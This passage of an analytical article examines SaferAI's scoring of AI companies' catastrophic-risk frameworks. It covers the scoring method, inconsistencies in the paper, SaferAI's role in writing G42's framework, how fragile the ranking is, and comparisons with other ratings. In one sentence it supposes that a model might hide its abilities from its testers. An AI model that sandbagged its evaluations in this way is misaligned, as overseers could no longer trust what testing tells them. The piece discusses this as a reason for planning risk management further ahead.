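Campos argued in *Some Top AI Labs Have 'Very Weak' Risk Management, Study Finds* that nuclear power, biosafety and aviation manage risk using very similar principles, even though they deal with very different objects.

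Those industries had advantages that AI companies lack. Their safety practices improved gradually as they learned from accidents, and aviation regulators can compare a permitted failure rate with decades of flights. Nobody has a comparable record of AI catastrophes. Stelling and colleagues recognise the difference, but they think AI companies should plan further ahead than older industries did, because some AI harms could be global or irreversible and a model might hide its abilities from its testers.

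This is a good reason to want numerical limits on risk, but it doesn't make the risk easier to estimate. Anthropic's experience with ASL-3 shows how hard estimating it can be. If a well-resourced company can't establish whether a risk is high or low, it can't show that the yearly chance of disaster is below 1%. Karnofsky also has a political objection. He thinks the stricter approach might make sense if there were broad support for treating AI like nuclear power and slowing it down as much as safety required, but he sees no such support.

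Risk analysis and evaluation is the dimension that relies most on such estimates. If the scores were averaged over the other three dimensions, the median would be 19% instead of 18%. Anthropic would score 39%, OpenAI 35% and G42 26%, and Meta would fall from fourth place to sixth. So the demand for probabilities affects the ranking in the middle of the table, but it doesn't explain why the scores are so low.

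### Judgment and errors

The scorers could choose from only seven marks: 0%, 10%, 25%, 50%, 75%, 90% and 100%. A "partially addressed" criterion gets 25% and a "moderately addressed" one gets 50%, and Stelling and colleagues admit that the boundary between them is not always sharp. One researcher scored three dimensions and another scored governance. Two more then reviewed everything, and the team discussed the scores until few disagreements remained.

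Reviewing a colleague's score is different from scoring the same text independently. The paper does not report how often two people scoring independently would agree, the usual measure of how much scores depend on the scorer. SaferAI does publish its quotations and reasoning for all 780 scores, so a company or critic can challenge any individual score.

The March 2026 version contains mistakes that readers can see without redoing any scoring. Its governance discussion gives five companies different scores from those in its results table.

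| Company | Governance score in the results table | Governance score in the discussion |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 35% | 39% |
| G42 | 38% | 42% |
| Microsoft | 24% | 27% |
| xAI | 16% | 19% |
| Google DeepMind | 11% | 12% |

*Both columns come from the March 2026 version. The newest table is within one point of the March table for all five companies.*

Every figure in the discussion is higher, so the discussion may use scores from an earlier round. The version also gives G42 both 10% and 25% for internal audit, and it understates the overall peer ceiling as 51%, which was later corrected to 54%. Some references don't fit the claims they accompany. The paper cites a study of contraceptive knowledge among Nigerian adolescents to show that companies respond to public evaluation, and a study of driving in fog to show how older industries learned about safety. These references don't affect any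 company's score, but they suggest that nobody checked the text very carefully.

### SaferAI's part in G42's framework

SaferAI helped write G42's framework, which it then ranked third. It discloses this in two footnotes, but its account of the scoring process mentions no extra check on G42's scores.

Favouritism by the scorers is possible, and anyone can look for it in the published reasoning. Even if every score were fair, a framework written with SaferAI's help is likely to contain the provisions its standard rewards, because SaferAI knows what they are. G42's 24% may therefore reflect what a company can put on paper with expert advice more than how seriously the company takes catastrophic risk. That is useful to know, since other companies could take the same advice, but it makes G42 a poor example of a smaller company outdoing the leading developers on its own.

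G42 leads fourth-placed Meta by three points. The two would be level if G42's governance score fell by about 12 points, from 38% to 26%. Several generous marks could have raised the governance score by that much, but a single one could not.

### How firm the ranking is

Small changes can reorder companies with similar scores. Take the criterion on whether a company's board has a risk committee. Governance is a quarter of the total, board oversight is a fifth of governance, and the committee is half of board oversight:

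0.25 × 0.20 × 0.50 = 0.025, or 2.5% of the total.

A company that moved from 0% to 50% on this one criterion would gain 1.25 points overall. Only one point separates Anthropic from OpenAI, and Meta from Google DeepMind. Anthropic gets 25% on this criterion because its board approves changes to the policy and receives safety reports but has no designated risk committee. A scorer who gave it 0% instead would remove more than half of its lead over OpenAI.

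| Change | Effect on the ranking |
|---|---|
| OpenAI gets 39% for governance, as in the March discussion | OpenAI ties with Anthropic |
| Governance counts for less than about 19% of the total | OpenAI passes Anthropic |
| Google DeepMind gets 50% for a board risk committee, up from 10% or less | Google DeepMind passes Meta |
| Risk treatment counts for more than about 32% of the total | Google DeepMind passes Meta |

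*Calculated from the rounded dimension scores. Where one dimension's weight changes, the other three share the rest equally.*

SaferAI chose the weights by its own judgment of what matters most, and a reasonable person could choose any of those in the table.

Larger gaps between scores are much more reliable. OpenAI is nine points ahead of G42, so G42 would need another 36 points in one dimension to catch up. NVIDIA, in ninth place, is nearly five points ahead of Magic. The scores therefore support dividing the companies into three groups: Anthropic and OpenAI at the top, seven companies from G42 to NVIDIA in the middle, and Magic, Naver and Cohere at the bottom. Within the middle group, no company is more than about three points ahead of the next.

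### Comparison with other ratings

AI Lab Watch, a scorecard by Zach Stein-Perlman, gives Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%, whereas SaferAI puts Meta one point ahead. Stelling and colleagues attribute the difference to what each rating covers. Meta's framework has more explicit commitments on risk modelling and monitoring after release, while Google DeepMind's has more discretionary language. Other ratings also cover safety research and model cards, where Google DeepMind does better.

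The Future of Life Institute's Summer 2026 index also ranks Google DeepMind highly, placing it in the top three with Anthropic and OpenAI. Meta rose from sixth to fourth, and xAI fell from fourth to seventh. Seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). They relied largely on public material and a survey that only five of the companies completed. xAI was among the four that did not respond.

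Both organisations put Anthropic first and xAI below the other four leading developers. The institute noticed a similar overlap in 2025, when it compared its results with SaferAI's July ratings in its newsletter. Some overlap is expected because both organisations read the same frameworks. The institute has also used SaferAI's ratings as an input to its index, so the two sets of results are not fully independent. The organisations disagree over Meta and Google DeepMind, whose positions are among the least certain in SaferAI's ranking.
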